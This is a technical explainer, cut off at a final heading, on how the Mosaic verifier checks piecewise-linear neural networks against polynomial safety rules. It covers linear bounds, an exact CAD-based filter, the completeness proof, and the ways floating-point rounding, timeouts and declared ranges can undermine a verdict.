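Linear atoms cannot contain a maximum, so Mosaic also has to remove any maximum in a bound. If the bound changes slope at a fixed value of one variable, say v = 50, Mosaic splits it into one case for each side of that value. The two cases overlap slightly so that breakpoints close together can share one cut.

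If the slope changes along a slanted boundary involving several variables, Mosaic does not split. It replaces the maximum of two linear functions f and g with a single linear function that is never smaller. Let D₁ be the largest value of f − g on the box of permitted values, and D₂ the largest value of g − f. If one of them is not positive, one function is at least as large as the other everywhere and there is nothing to approximate. Otherwise, write

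max(f, g) = g + ReLU(f − g).

The difference f − g lies between −D₂ and D₁. The triangle that Planet uses to relax a neuron gives an upper line for a ReLU over exactly such a range:

ReLU(f − g) ≤ D₁·(f − g + D₂)/(D₁ + D₂).

Substituting this into the previous line gives

max(f, g) ≤ μf + (1 − μ)g + c,

with μ = D₁/(D₁ + D₂) and c = D₁D₂/(D₁ + D₂).

The bound is exact where f and g differ most in either direction. Its error is largest, at c, where f and g are equal. D₁ and D₂ are easy to compute because a linear function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, and the sign of each coefficient determines which end of that variable's range to use.

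As a check, if f = x and g = −x on [−1, 1], their maximum is |x|. Then D₁ = D₂ = 2, μ = 1/2 and c = 1, and the bound is x/2 − x/2 + 1 = 1. This equals |x| at both ends of the interval and is too high by 1 at x = 0.

Teuber and colleagues derive the bound differently, by requiring a shifted mixture of f and g to match the maximum at the two points of largest difference. They describe the bound as new to the best of their knowledge, but the derivation through ReLU shows that it is close to older work. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that Planet's triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so nobody can lower the line knowing only the range of the difference between f and g.

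Using the difference f − g can give a tighter bound on the maximum when f and g share variables. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) gives a linear upper bound that uses only the separate range of each argument. For f = x and g = x/2 on [−1, 1], that bound is 0.75 + 0.25x, while Mosaic's is 0.25 + 0.75x. At x = −1, Mosaic's bound equals the true maximum of −0.5, while the other bound is 0.5.

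### One approximation for all tiles

Mosaic could instead cut the query into tiles first and then approximate the polynomials separately in each. The bounds would be tighter, since the error of a chord shrinks with the square of the interval's width. Teuber and colleagues decided against this because neighbouring tiles would then overlap.

Suppose that z lies between 0 and 2 and the query treats inputs with z² ≤ 2 differently from those with z² > 2. The boundary is at about 1.41. For z² ≤ 2, the tangent at z = 1 gives the outer bound 2z − 1 ≤ 2, or z ≤ 1.5. For z² > 2, the chord bound z² ≤ 2z gives the outer bound z > 1. If a program approximated the two cases separately, the verifier would analyze the network twice for inputs with z between 1 and 1.5. With several nonlinear atoms, the regions covered twice can overlap, and the number of repeated visits can double with each atom.

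With one global approximation, both bounds belong to the same formula. The atom z ≤ 1 is the inner bound of z² ≤ 2 and z ≤ 1.5 is the outer bound, which produces three separate tiles:

- For z ≤ 1, the condition z² ≤ 2 is certainly true.
- For z > 1.5, it is certainly false.
- For 1 < z ≤ 1.5, it can be either.

The verifier explores the middle tile once, with the output cases of both branches. The exact check later determines which branch applies at each reported violation.

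### Why tighter is not always faster

Teuber and colleagues measured the effect of linearization on their cruise-control networks. The smaller network has two layers of 64 ReLUs and the larger has four. They tested the larger one again after further training. N is the number of line segments OVERT uses per stretch. The last column gives the number of regions that the linear verifier reported and the exact check rejected as spurious, for the larger network before further training.

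| Approximation | Smaller network | Larger network | Larger network, retrained | Spurious regions, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s | 5,658 |
| N = 1 | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s | 1,889 |
| N = 2 | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s | 5,604 |
| N = 3 | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s | 1,306 |

Using the coarsest approximation was faster than using none on all three networks, by a factor of 2.6 on the larger one. The speedup was smaller on the small network, which has fewer false alarms to remove, so the time spent constructing the bounds offsets more of the time saved.

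The pattern does not hold beyond N = 1. On the larger network, N = 2 left almost as many spurious regions as no approximation and took 72 seconds longer. N = 3 left the fewest but was 52 seconds slower than N = 1. Teuber and colleagues suspect two causes: finer approximations create more queries, each with its own overhead, and removing the additional maxima may make the final bounds looser than at a lower N.

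A small example shows how the second cause can arise. Let u = v + Ta, a combination of an input and an output, and suppose that u lies between −1 and 1. With one segment, the upper bound on u² is the chord u² ≤ 1. With two segments, it is the tighter |u|, but this is a maximum over several variables, and Mosaic's formula turns it back into 1, so the second segment gains nothing. With three segments, OVERT writes the bound as a sum of four peaked functions, one for each endpoint or breakpoint. If a program replaces each function separately with a linear upper bound, the errors add up, and the resulting bound at u = 0 is at least 1.17, which is looser than the chord's bound of 1.

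This fits the high count at N = 2, but the count depends on more than tightness, since a linear region that crosses several tiles is counted once for each and adding tiles can therefore raise the count by itself. Teuber and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences such as 47 against 53 seconds are hard to interpret. The gap between 87 and 300 seconds is less likely to be due to chance. But N = 2 was the slowest setting for the larger network and the fastest after retraining, so no setting is best for every network, even among networks of the same size. Teuber and colleagues concentrated on N = 1 and left a closer study to future work.

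Sidrane and colleagues encoded the network and the same kind of bounds together as one mixed-integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers). They found that adding segments to the bounds did not immediately make the program harder to solve. The solver was much more sensitive to the whole-number variables from the network, so they could use enough segments to keep the relative error below 2%. In Mosaic, by contrast, another breakpoint in an input variable can split a tile, which requires another run of the path enumerator.

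SMT solvers that add linear conditions on demand also have to balance precision against computation time. According to *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2026), tighter conditions reduce the number of rounds, but simpler ones make each round faster. Mosaic has only one round, so the exact check must handle any false alarms its bounds leave.

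## How are spurious counterexamples removed, and why does that give completeness?

With tangents at 0 and 1, the linear verifier still reports the tent's region [0, 1], because the output x = z satisfies both outer bounds for z between 0.3 and 0.7. These points are all spurious counterexamples: they satisfy the simplified query but not the original one. Mosaic determines this by checking the original polynomial on the whole region at once.

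### Checking the reported region

The network computes x = z throughout the region, so z can replace x in the original atom. The question is then whether any z between 0 and 1 satisfies z > z² + 0.3, or equivalently

z² − z + 0.3 < 0.

A quadratic z² + bz + c has real roots only if its discriminant, b² − 4c, is at least zero. Here the discriminant is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the curve never touches zero. Since it opens upward, it is positive everywhere, and the region contains no violation. The verifier reports nothing in the other tile, z > 1, so the tent is safe.

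The answer depends on the constant in the rule:

| Constant | Points reported by the linear query | Discriminant | Real violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 < z < 0.8 | 0.2 | about 0.276 < z < 0.724 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 < z < 0.75 | 0 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.3 < z < 0.7 | −0.2 | none |

With 0.2, the tent is unsafe, but the linear query also flags some harmless points on either side of the real violations. Suppose the verifier returns z = 0.22. The output there is 0.22, below the limit of 0.2484, so this point is spurious. A program that tested only this point and then discarded the region would miss the violation at z = 0.5 and could wrongly answer "safe". Mosaic therefore expands each counterexample to its linear region before checking it.

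### Why better approximations are not enough

An alternative is to keep tightening the linear bounds until the spurious counterexamples disappear. This works for the constant 0.3, because the tangent at z = 0.4 leaves only points with z > 0.7, the tangent at z = 0.6 leaves only points with z < 0.3, and no point satisfies both.

For 0.25, refinement can go on forever. The exact condition is (z − 0.5)² < 0, which is never true, but the curve z² + 0.25 touches the line x = z at z = 0.5. A tangent at any other point t lies (t − 0.5)² below the curve at z = 0.5, so the network's output there is above the tangent and the linear query still returns a violation. This spurious counterexample remains for any finite set of tangents that doesn't include the one at z = 0.5.

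Suppose a program adds a tangent at each spurious point the verifier returns. A tangent at t removes the points on t's side of 0.5, up to the midpoint between t and 0.5. If the verifier returns z = 0.3, the new tangent leaves z > 0.4. If it then returns 0.42, the next tangent leaves z > 0.46, and a tangent at 0.47 leaves z > 0.485. Tangents at points other than 0.5 keep shrinking the gap but never close it, so the loop ends only if the verifier happens to return exactly 0.5.

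An exact tie is unlikely in a trained network, but near ties also take a lot of computation. Tangents spaced w apart fall short of the parabola by up to w²/4. Ruling out false alarms when the safety margin is one millionth would require tangents 0.002 apart, or about 1,500 of them between −1 and 2. The margin isn't known in advance, and each additional bound can create more tiles.

Refinement can also fail to confirm a real violation. For example, on the region where x = z, the only solution of the atom x·z = 0.5 is z = √0.5, which is irrational. A linear solver that works with fractions, like the one in *Invariant Checking of NRA Transition Systems via Incremental Reduction to LRA* (2018), will never return this point. *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* adds a step for inferring a real solution from an approximate one, but it does not always succeed.

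Some methods accept a weaker guarantee. In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) allow a solver to answer either that the formula has no solution or that a version loosened by a small amount δ has one. If δ is 0.001, the loosened rule could be x > z² + 0.249, which the tent satisfies at z = 0.5. Both answers are then correct for the constant 0.25, so the solver may return either one, and a safe network can look unsafe. *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints* (2021) proves this guarantee for a method based on linear approximations if all variables are bounded. According to *More is Less* (Promies, Nalbach and colleagues, 2025), neither that method nor incremental linearization is complete in the strict sense.

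### The filter step

Mosaic calls its exact check the filter. For each counterexample region, given by a polytope P and an affine function ω, an SMT solver for polynomial arithmetic receives four conditions:

- The tile's linear query holds for z and x.
- The tile's stored nonlinear formula holds for z and x.
- The input z lies in P.
- The output is x = ω(z).

Teuber and colleagues prove that these conditions have a common solution exactly when the region contains a real counterexample for this tile. This is because ω equals the network on P, so any solution pairs an input with the network's actual output. If no solution exists, Mosaic rejects the region as spurious and moves on to the next.

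The last condition also makes it possible to eliminate the outputs. In the cruise-control study, for example, Teuber and colleagues use T = 0.1 and B = 100. Suppose that on some region the network computes the acceleration a = −2p − 5v + 10. Substituting this into the condition 2B·(p + Tv + T²a/2) > (v + Ta)² gives

198p + 15v + 10 > (0.5v − 0.2p + 1)².

Only the two inputs remain, and the polynomial stays quadratic, because replacing a variable with an affine function never raises the degree.

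Teuber and colleagues write that the size of the formula is independent of the size of the network. This is true of the number of variables, but the description of P can include one linear inequality for each neuron whose phase limits the region, so the formula can still get longer as the network grows. The extra length matters much less than additional variables would. The linearity of these inequalities also helps because, as Promies and colleagues explain, combining a polynomial with a linear one requires only a substitution. Their method even adds linear polynomials deliberately to avoid more demanding calculations.

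The checks were fast in the cruise-control study. Without linearization, N³V rejected 5,658 regions of the larger network in a run of 228 seconds, so the checks took at most about 0.04 seconds per rejected region on average.

### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

With one input, as in the tent example, the filter only needs to find the roots of some polynomials and test a point on each side of them. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which George Collins introduced in 1975, extends this idea to several variables. Tarski's earlier procedure had proved that the problem was decidable, but its running time outgrows every fixed tower of powers of 2, so it was of no practical use (Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues, 2020, *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints*).

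CAD eliminates the variables one by one (projection), then restores them one by one (lifting). *Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT* (Babatunde, England and Sadeghimanesh, 2026) illustrates the result with the unit circle. To decide whether u² + w² < 1 has a solution, CAD proceeds as follows.

1. **Project.** Treat u² + w² − 1 as a quadratic in w. Its discriminant is 4(1 − u²), which is zero at u = −1 and u = 1. These are the only places where the number of roots in w can change.
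2. **Split the u-axis.** The two values cut the axis into five pieces: the points −1 and 1, the interval between them, and the two outer intervals.
3. **Lift.** Choose one value of u from each piece, such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. For these values, the polynomial has 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 roots in w, which cut the vertical lines into 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 pieces.
4. **Test.** This gives 13 cells, with one sample point each. Only the point inside the circle satisfies the inequality.

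CAD is exact even when a root is irrational. A program can store √0.5 as "the root of z² − 0.5 between 0 and 1" and calculate with that description without rounding. CAD would therefore find the one counterexample to x·z = 0.5 that a search through fractions cannot reach. It also handles the tie in the tent example correctly, because one of its sample points is z = 0.5, where (z − 0.5)² is zero, not negative.

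Projection takes most of the computation. With several polynomials, it also has to record where their curves cross, by combining pairs of polynomials into new ones. The next elimination combines these again. If the original polynomials have degree d and there are n variables, Promies and colleagues give a worst-case degree on the order of d^(2^n).

### Faster searches based on the same algebra

The filter needs only one solution or a proof that none exists, so it doesn't need every cell. Two newer methods therefore try a sample point first and use CAD's algebra only to learn from points that fail.

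NLSAT, developed by Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura, assigns numbers to variables in the same search that assigns truth values to atoms. It is the main algorithm for nonlinear real arithmetic in Z3, according to *Improving NLSAT for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic* (2024), and Z3 is the solver that N³V uses. Promies and colleagues give a small example. Suppose the formula is "u² + w² < 1 or w > 0", and the solver makes the first condition true and tries u = 2. Then w² would have to be below −3, which is impossible. The same conflict occurs for every u above 1, so the solver learns the clause

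not (u² + w² < 1) or u ≤ 1.

This rules out infinitely many values of u after testing one. The atom u ≤ 1 does not appear in the original formula, whereas clauses in ordinary DPLL(T) only recombine existing atoms.

Cylindrical algebraic coverings, which Ábrahám and colleagues introduced, collect excluded regions until they cover the whole space. The regions may overlap, so they can be larger and fewer than CAD's cells. Babatunde and colleagues demonstrate this with three conditions that have no common solution: w > u + 1, w > 1 − u and w < 0.

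1. The solver tries u = 0. Then w would have to be above 1 and below 0. The conflict between w > u + 1 and w < 0 persists for every u > −1, so the solver excludes all of these values.
2. It tries u = −3, which is still allowed. Now w would have to be above 4 and below 0. The conflict between w > 1 − u and w < 0 persists for every u < 1.
3. The two excluded ranges cover the whole u-axis, so there is no solution.

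The solver has covered the plane with four cells, while a full CAD for the same three polynomials has 43.

Both methods learn from conflicts, but they store the results differently. NLSAT adds clauses to the Boolean search, where they remain available for the rest of the run. Ábrahám and colleagues argue that the large number of clauses makes NLSAT harder to scale. Their method keeps the excluded ranges inside the arithmetic procedure and returns only a set of conflicting conditions, so it can serve as an ordinary theory solver in DPLL(T). The original version accepts only a list of conditions that must all hold, while the filter's formula usually contains "or". Either a SAT solver can handle the "or" separately, or the solver can use the extension to arbitrary Boolean structure in *Extensions of the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering Method for Quantifiers* (Nalbach and Kremer, 2024).

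Babatunde and colleagues write that methods based on CAD are the only complete procedures anyone has implemented for this kind of arithmetic. Many solvers combine one with a faster, incomplete method. A complete procedure always reaches an answer eventually, but it can take a long time. SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_NRA logic in the Model Validation Track* (2025) shows that the best solver, SMT-RAT, found solutions to 2,090 of 2,777 polynomial problems, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem.

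### The proof of soundness and completeness

Mosaic's main theorem covers piecewise linear networks and polynomial queries with declared ranges for all inputs and outputs. It states that Mosaic returns "unsafe" exactly when some input z and the network's output g(z) lie within these ranges and satisfy the query. So if an engineer declared that the tent's output lies between 0 and 1, Mosaic would not count an output of 1.5 as a violation.

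The proof combines five facts, most of which come from earlier steps of the algorithm:

1. **Linearization preserves the query.** Within the declared ranges, adding the linear bounds doesn't change which points satisfy it.
2. **Decomposition preserves the query.** A point satisfies the query exactly when it satisfies both the linear query and the stored nonlinear formula of at least one tile.
3. **Enumeration is exhaustive.** For each tile, the counterexample regions together contain every input that, paired with the network's output, satisfies the linear query.
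4. **The filter is exact.** It accepts a region exactly when the region contains a real counterexample for the tile.
5. **Every step ends.** There are finitely many tiles and linear regions, and real arithmetic is decidable, so each filter check also ends.

To prove soundness, suppose that a real counterexample z exists. By the first two facts, z and g(z) satisfy both parts of the query for some tile. They therefore satisfy that tile's linear query, so one of the enumerated regions contains z. When the filter checks this region, z is a solution, so Mosaic answers "unsafe" then, if it hasn't already. Mosaic therefore never answers "safe" when a counterexample exists.

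In the other direction, Mosaic answers "unsafe" only after the filter has found values of z and x that satisfy all four of its conditions. Since z lies in P and x = ω(z), x is the network's real output for z. The pair also satisfies both parts of the tile's query, so it satisfies the linearized query by the second fact and the original query by the first. The violation is therefore real, and together with termination, this makes Mosaic a complete verifier.

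The proof does not depend on how tight the linear bounds are. Mosaic would still be complete with very loose bounds, or with none, because the filter would reject the additional spurious counterexamples. Linearization affects only the running time, as long as the bounds are valid.

### What happens if one component is incomplete?

The components can fail in different ways:

| Component | Shortcoming | Effect on Mosaic |
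|---|---|---|
| Linearization | Loose bounds | More false alarms to filter, but correct answers |
| Linearization | Bounds that are wrong within the declared ranges | "Safe" can be wrong |
| Decomposition | Keeps impossible combinations of atoms | More work, but correct answers |
| Decomposition | Loses a possible combination | "Safe" can be wrong |
| Enumeration | Misses a counterexample region | "Safe" can be wrong |
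| Filter | Missing | "Unsafe" can be wrong |
| Filter | Guarantees only δ-completeness | "Unsafe" can be wrong |
| Filter | Gives up on some regions | There may be no definite answer |

Mosaic uses arithmetic solvers in both the decomposition and the filter, but only the filter's solver has to be complete. During the decomposition, a solver tries to discard combinations of atoms that cannot all be true at once. If it can't decide about a combination, Mosaic can keep it, since an impossible combination adds no points to the query. If the filter's solver can't decide about a region, Mosaic can't determine whether the network is safe unless it finds a real violation in another region.

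A similar problem arises if an incomplete verifier replaces the path enumerator. Such a verifier may return "unknown" for a linear query without providing an input, so Mosaic can neither rule out a violation nor find a region to filter. If the verifier is sound and returns "safe" for every linear query, Mosaic can still conclude that the network is safe, because any real counterexample would satisfy one of these queries.

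Without the filter, Mosaic would therefore still be sound and could still prove some networks safe, but it could not tell a spurious counterexample from a real one. This was a problem for one of the aircraft networks in Teuber and colleagues' study, which they could prove safe only with the filter. Even with all components in place, time limits and rounding can undermine the guarantee in practice, as the next section explains.

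### The worst-case running time

Mosaic's worst-case bound, 2^(M + N + 2^I) for M atoms, N ReLUs and I inputs, is easier to understand as a product:

2^M × 2^N × 2^(2^I).

The first factor is the maximum number of truth assignments to the atoms, and the second is the maximum number of activation patterns. The third is the cost of a CAD check on one region, with one variable per input. A direct encoding gives CAD the neurons as well, so its bound is

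2^M × 2^(2^(N + I)).

For the tent, with four atoms, two neurons and one input, the bound is 2^8 = 256 for Mosaic and 2^12 = 4,096 for the direct encoding. Each additional neuron doubles Mosaic's bound but squares the CAD factor in the direct encoding, so the gap widens quickly for larger networks. When Teuber and colleagues gave direct encodings of the larger cruise-control network to six general solvers, none returned a definite answer.

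But each additional input also squares the CAD factor in Mosaic's bound. This factor is 16 for two inputs, 256 for three and about 4 billion for five. For nine inputs it is about 10^154, far more than the 10^81 possible activation patterns of an aircraft network with 270 ReLUs. In the worst case, the polynomial checks then limit verification more than the size of the network does.

In both formulas, M stands for the atoms that the SAT solver has to assign. For Mosaic, these include the atoms added by linearization. Tighter bounds can therefore increase the worst case even when they reduce the number of spurious counterexamples.

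The comparison also depends on using CAD. The filter only has to determine whether a solution exists, and Ábrahám and colleagues point out that this can in theory be done in singly exponential time. Nobody has implemented an algorithm that achieves this in general. If someone did, the direct encoding would no longer be doubly exponential in the number of neurons, and Mosaic's worst-case advantage would be much smaller. With the solvers available now, the best candidates for Mosaic are controllers with only a few inputs, such as the two in cruise control. An image classifier with 784 input pixels would give the filter polynomials in 784 variables.

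## What can still make a "complete" answer wrong or missing?

Mosaic's completeness theorem assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited time. Software has neither, so N³V's answer can be wrong or missing even though the theorem is correct. The theorem also covers only certain networks and rules.

### One network, three answers

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits. Even 0.1 has no exact binary form, and the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015.

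Such small errors matter when a rule has no safety margin. With the constant 0.25, the tent's output touches the limit z² + 0.25 at z = 0.5 but never exceeds it. Suppose that a network computes the same tent with different weights:

g(z) = 10·ReLU(0.1z) − 20·ReLU(0.1z − 0.1).

At z = 0.5 the second neuron is off and the limit is 0.5. Whether the network breaks the rule there depends on which version of it we mean:

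| Version of the network | Output at z = 0.5 | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as written, exact arithmetic | 0.5 | no |
| 32-bit weights, exact arithmetic | about 0.5000000075 | yes |
| 32-bit weights, 32-bit arithmetic | 0.5 | no |

In the last row, the computer rounds 0.5000000075 back to 0.5, the nearest 32-bit number. A verifier that reads the stored weights and uses exact arithmetic should return "unsafe", although the running network produces exactly 0.5 at this point.

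The verifier may check a different network from the one that will run. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it checks a translation into the ONNX file format, which has no formal semantics. For example, the ONNX documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence.

Rounding inside the verifier can affect Mosaic in three ways. Path enumerators such as nnenum solve their linear programs in floating-point arithmetic. If a linear program wrongly reports that a piece overlaps the bad outputs, the exact filter later rejects the piece, so the error doesn't affect the answer. If it wrongly reports no overlap, the filter never receives the piece, and a "safe" answer can be wrong. The enumerator may also round the affine function ω that it passes to the filter. In the example above, 32-bit arithmetic turns 10 × 0.1 into exactly 1, so the filter, though exact, would check x = z and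 miss the violation in the second row.

### Attacks on complete verifiers

Wrong answers of this kind are not only theoretical. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a ReLU network into a mixed-integer program and solves it with Gurobi. They trained image classifiers to resist small disturbances, then searched for images that MIPVerify certified as safe but that an attacker could still get misclassified. The search has three steps:

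1. **Find an image close to the limit.** Darken a photograph until MIPVerify still certifies it but would refuse if the brightness factor changed by another 10⁻⁷.
2. **Find the weakest point.** Use MIPVerify itself to find the permitted disturbance that brings the classifier closest to a mistake.
3. **Let rounding do the rest.** Change the pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ and keep the changes that reduce the classifier's confidence, until it makes a mistake.

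The third step works because tiny input changes make the rounding errors vary irregularly, even when no ReLU changes phase. Jia and Rinard found such images for all five convolution implementations they tested, which ran on CPUs and GPUs. They also proved that near-ties exist in any continuous network that classifies some input robustly and does not give every input the same class. Some input between the robust one and an input of another class has a margin as small as the attacker likes.

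The attack needs a deliberate search for near-ties, so it doesn't show that a typical "safe" answer is wrong. The tent with the constant 0.3 has a margin of 0.05, which is more than six million times the rounding error in the table. An engineer can create such a margin by verifying a slightly stricter rule, if the largest possible rounding error is known.

A margin is less useful when the attacker also designs the network. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. The order in which a neuron adds three numbers can therefore act as a hidden switch. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) used rounding errors to hide a backdoor from MIPVerify.

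*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) extended this idea to deployed networks, with backdoors that depend on the number format or the order of operations. MIPVerify completely missed two order-based backdoors and falsely reported that the network classified 97% of the test images correctly and robustly. Such errors matter most when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from someone it doesn't trust.

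### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check an "unsafe" answer by running the counterexample through the deployed network, but checking a "safe" answer requires a proof. Proof-producing verifiers such as Marabou record their tree of case splits and a short calculation for each leaf (a branch that needs no further splits). These calculations use Farkas' lemma, which PICID also uses to learn clauses.

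Suppose the question is whether the tent's output x can reach 1.5. As before, b₂ is the sum entering neuron 2, and f₁ and f₂ are the neurons' outputs. The proof has three leaves, and at each one the verifier adds up the network's equations in a way that contradicts the bounds:

| Leaf | Combined equation | Smallest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 off | x − f₁ + 2f₂ = 0 | 1.5 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | x − b₂ + 2f₂ − 1 = 0 | 0.5 |
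| Both on | x + b₂ − 1 = 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, for instance, x is at least 1.5, b₂ is at most 0 and f₂ is at least 0, so the left side cannot be 0. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case and repeats these sums. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found them, so rounding errors during the search don't matter if the final sums are correct. If a sum fails the check, the answer is unconfirmed but may still be right.

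The checker is a program too, so it can contain errors. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and has not been proved correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement that calculates with unlimited precision. They wrote it in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them, and proved that whenever the checker accepts a proof, the query has no solution.

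They tested it on queries with proofs smaller than 5 MB: 276 about vehicle collisions and 180 about a robot's navigation. The networks had 137 and 32 ReLUs, and both checkers accepted every proof.

| Average time per query | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou solves the query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Original checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

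Solving a query and checking the result in Imandra takes five to six times as long as solving it without the check. Desmartin and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to exact arithmetic and to data structures chosen to make proofs easier.

The experiment also ran without lemmas, which Marabou needs for larger networks. A lemma is a step that derives a tighter bound from a ReLU. For example, if a neuron's output f is at most 5, its incoming sum b can't exceed 5 either. Linear equations alone don't imply this, so each lemma needs its own proof rule. Desmartin and colleagues implemented these rules in Imandra but had not yet proved them correct.

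Lemmas also make proofs very large, because Marabou stores every one it derives, whether or not the final proof uses it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing the unused ones. When Marabou closes a leaf, the method traces each bound used in the final sum back to the lemma that produced it. It does the same for the lemmas that lemma depends on, then looks for dependencies it can drop. Lemmas that remain unused can be deleted immediately, which also saves memory during the search. On average, the best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark, while verification took 7% to 20% longer.

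None of this work covers polynomial atoms. (Desmartin and colleagues prove a "polynomial Farkas lemma", but its polynomials are all linear.) To certify a "safe" answer from Mosaic, a checker would also need proofs that the linear bounds are valid, that the tiles cover the whole query, and that every region rejected by the filter is free of violations. For the tent with the constant 0.3, that last proof takes one line:

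z² − z + 0.3 = (z − 0.5)² + 0.05.

A square is never negative, so the left side is always positive. For polynomials in several variables, such a certificate can be much longer and harder to find.

### Rounding outward

Another remedy is to account for rounding errors during the calculation. Interval arithmetic stores each unknown number as a lower and an upper bound, and rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up so that the true value stays between them. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) introduced JET, a verifier that does this on graphics processors.

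JET starts with a box containing all permitted inputs. It passes bounds forward through the network and backward from the bad outputs, and discards the box if the two conflict. Otherwise it tests the box's midpoint as a possible counterexample, then cuts the box in half and repeats. It stops cutting when a box reaches a width of 10⁻⁶. If boxes of that width remain and JET has found no counterexample, it answers "unknown".

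Unlike the proof checkers, this method can in principle handle polynomial atoms, because it can compute bounds on z² as easily as on a weighted sum. On the tent's region [0, 1], where x = z, boxes narrower than 0.05 are enough to prove safety for the constant 0.3. For the constant 0.25, which x − z² equals exactly at z = 0.5, JET would never discard the box around that point. In a box of width w centered there, x can be as large as 0.5 + w/2 and z² as small as (0.5 − w/2)². The upper bound on x − z² − 0.25 is then w − w²/4, which is positive for every box that fits in the region. Tsao and Talbot suggest a smaller minimum width when the answer is "unknown", but that does not help here because the bound is positive at every width.

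Their own tests cover only linear conditions on the output. They ran nine of the 100 problems in a benchmark with known answers, limited each run to five minutes, and turned off the other tools' quick searches for counterexamples.

| Verifier | Correct answers | Wrong "safe" answers |
|---|---|---|
| JET | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 |
| PyRAT, processor version with outward rounding | 1 | 0 |
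| PyRAT, graphics version without it | 1 | 2 |
| αβ-CROWN, processor version | 0 | 2 |
| αβ-CROWN, graphics version | 0 | 1 |

JET made no mistakes but timed out on seven problems. αβ-CROWN had answered all 100 correctly in the 2025 competition, so its errors here depend on settings that few people would choose. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, though a test this small can't rule out other bugs.

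They also report that Gurobi's solution to six equations with sines and cosines lay outside the intervals guaranteed to contain the true solution. The difference is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. This shows that Gurobi's solutions are approximate, which is a weaker finding than a wrong verdict would be.

Jia and Rinard mention two further options. An SMT solver can model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, but this is too slow for the verifiers in use. Engineers can instead deploy a quantized network, which uses whole-number arithmetic and so has no floating-point errors. The verifier must then check the quantized network itself, and Mosaic would have to treat every rounding step as another boundary between linear pieces.

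### When the solver runs out of time

A solver for polynomial arithmetic can return "unknown", run for too long, or run out of memory. All three happened when Teuber and colleagues gave general solvers the entire larger cruise-control network as one formula. Z3 returned "unknown" after 510 seconds, and a variant called Z3++ did so after 2,550. Three other solvers were still running after 12 hours, and Mathematica ran out of memory. Mosaic's filter sends its solver much smaller problems, but it may send thousands of them, and a single hard one can delay the rest.

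N³V can therefore limit the time for each region. Every counterexample region then ends up in one of three groups:

- **Confirmed:** the solver found a real violation.
- **Rejected:** the solver proved that there is none.
- **Unresolved:** the solver returned "unknown" or ran out of time.

Unresolved regions don't matter once another region is confirmed. If none is, the program must not report "safe".

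N³V still gives a weaker guarantee that every violation lies in a confirmed or unresolved region, so all inputs outside those regions are safe. If the filter timed out on the tent's region [0, 1], for example, N³V could still guarantee that the rest of the range from −1 to 2 is safe. In a study of an airship controller, Teuber and colleagues set a limit of four seconds per region, so N³V could list every potentially unsafe region but confirm only some. Such a list may include harmless regions, and its length is a poor measure of how unsafe the network is. Rerunning the unresolved checks with more time can shorten the list but not add to it.

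If the path enumerator is interrupted, however, the pieces it hasn't processed are not on any list. The program's guarantee then covers only the tiles it has finished, unless it also reports the unprocessed pieces as unresolved.

### Outside the declared ranges

Mosaic's theorem applies only within the ranges that the user declares. For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues declared ranges of 0 to 100 for the gap, −200 to 200 for the relative velocity and −100 to 100 for the network's acceleration output. An acceleration of 150 would therefore not count as a violation.

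Mosaic can miss an error if the car's software limits the network's acceleration output afterwards. For example, if the network outputs 150 and the software reduces it to 100, the car accelerates at 100 in a situation where that may be dangerous and that Mosaic has not checked. An engineer can fix this by proving separately that the outputs stay in range, which is a linear query, or by adding the limit to the network as a few more ReLUs before verification.

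Teuber and colleagues' safety proof has no time limit, but it covers only journeys that stay within the input ranges. If the gap grows to 120, which is outside its range, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the gap later shrinks.

The method also requires a network made of linear pieces. The verifier can often leave out a final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, because it doesn't change which score is largest. But a sigmoid network has no linear regions, so the method can't extend a single counterexample to a region with an exact affine function, and the filter has nothing to check.

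### Sines, exponentials and δ-sat

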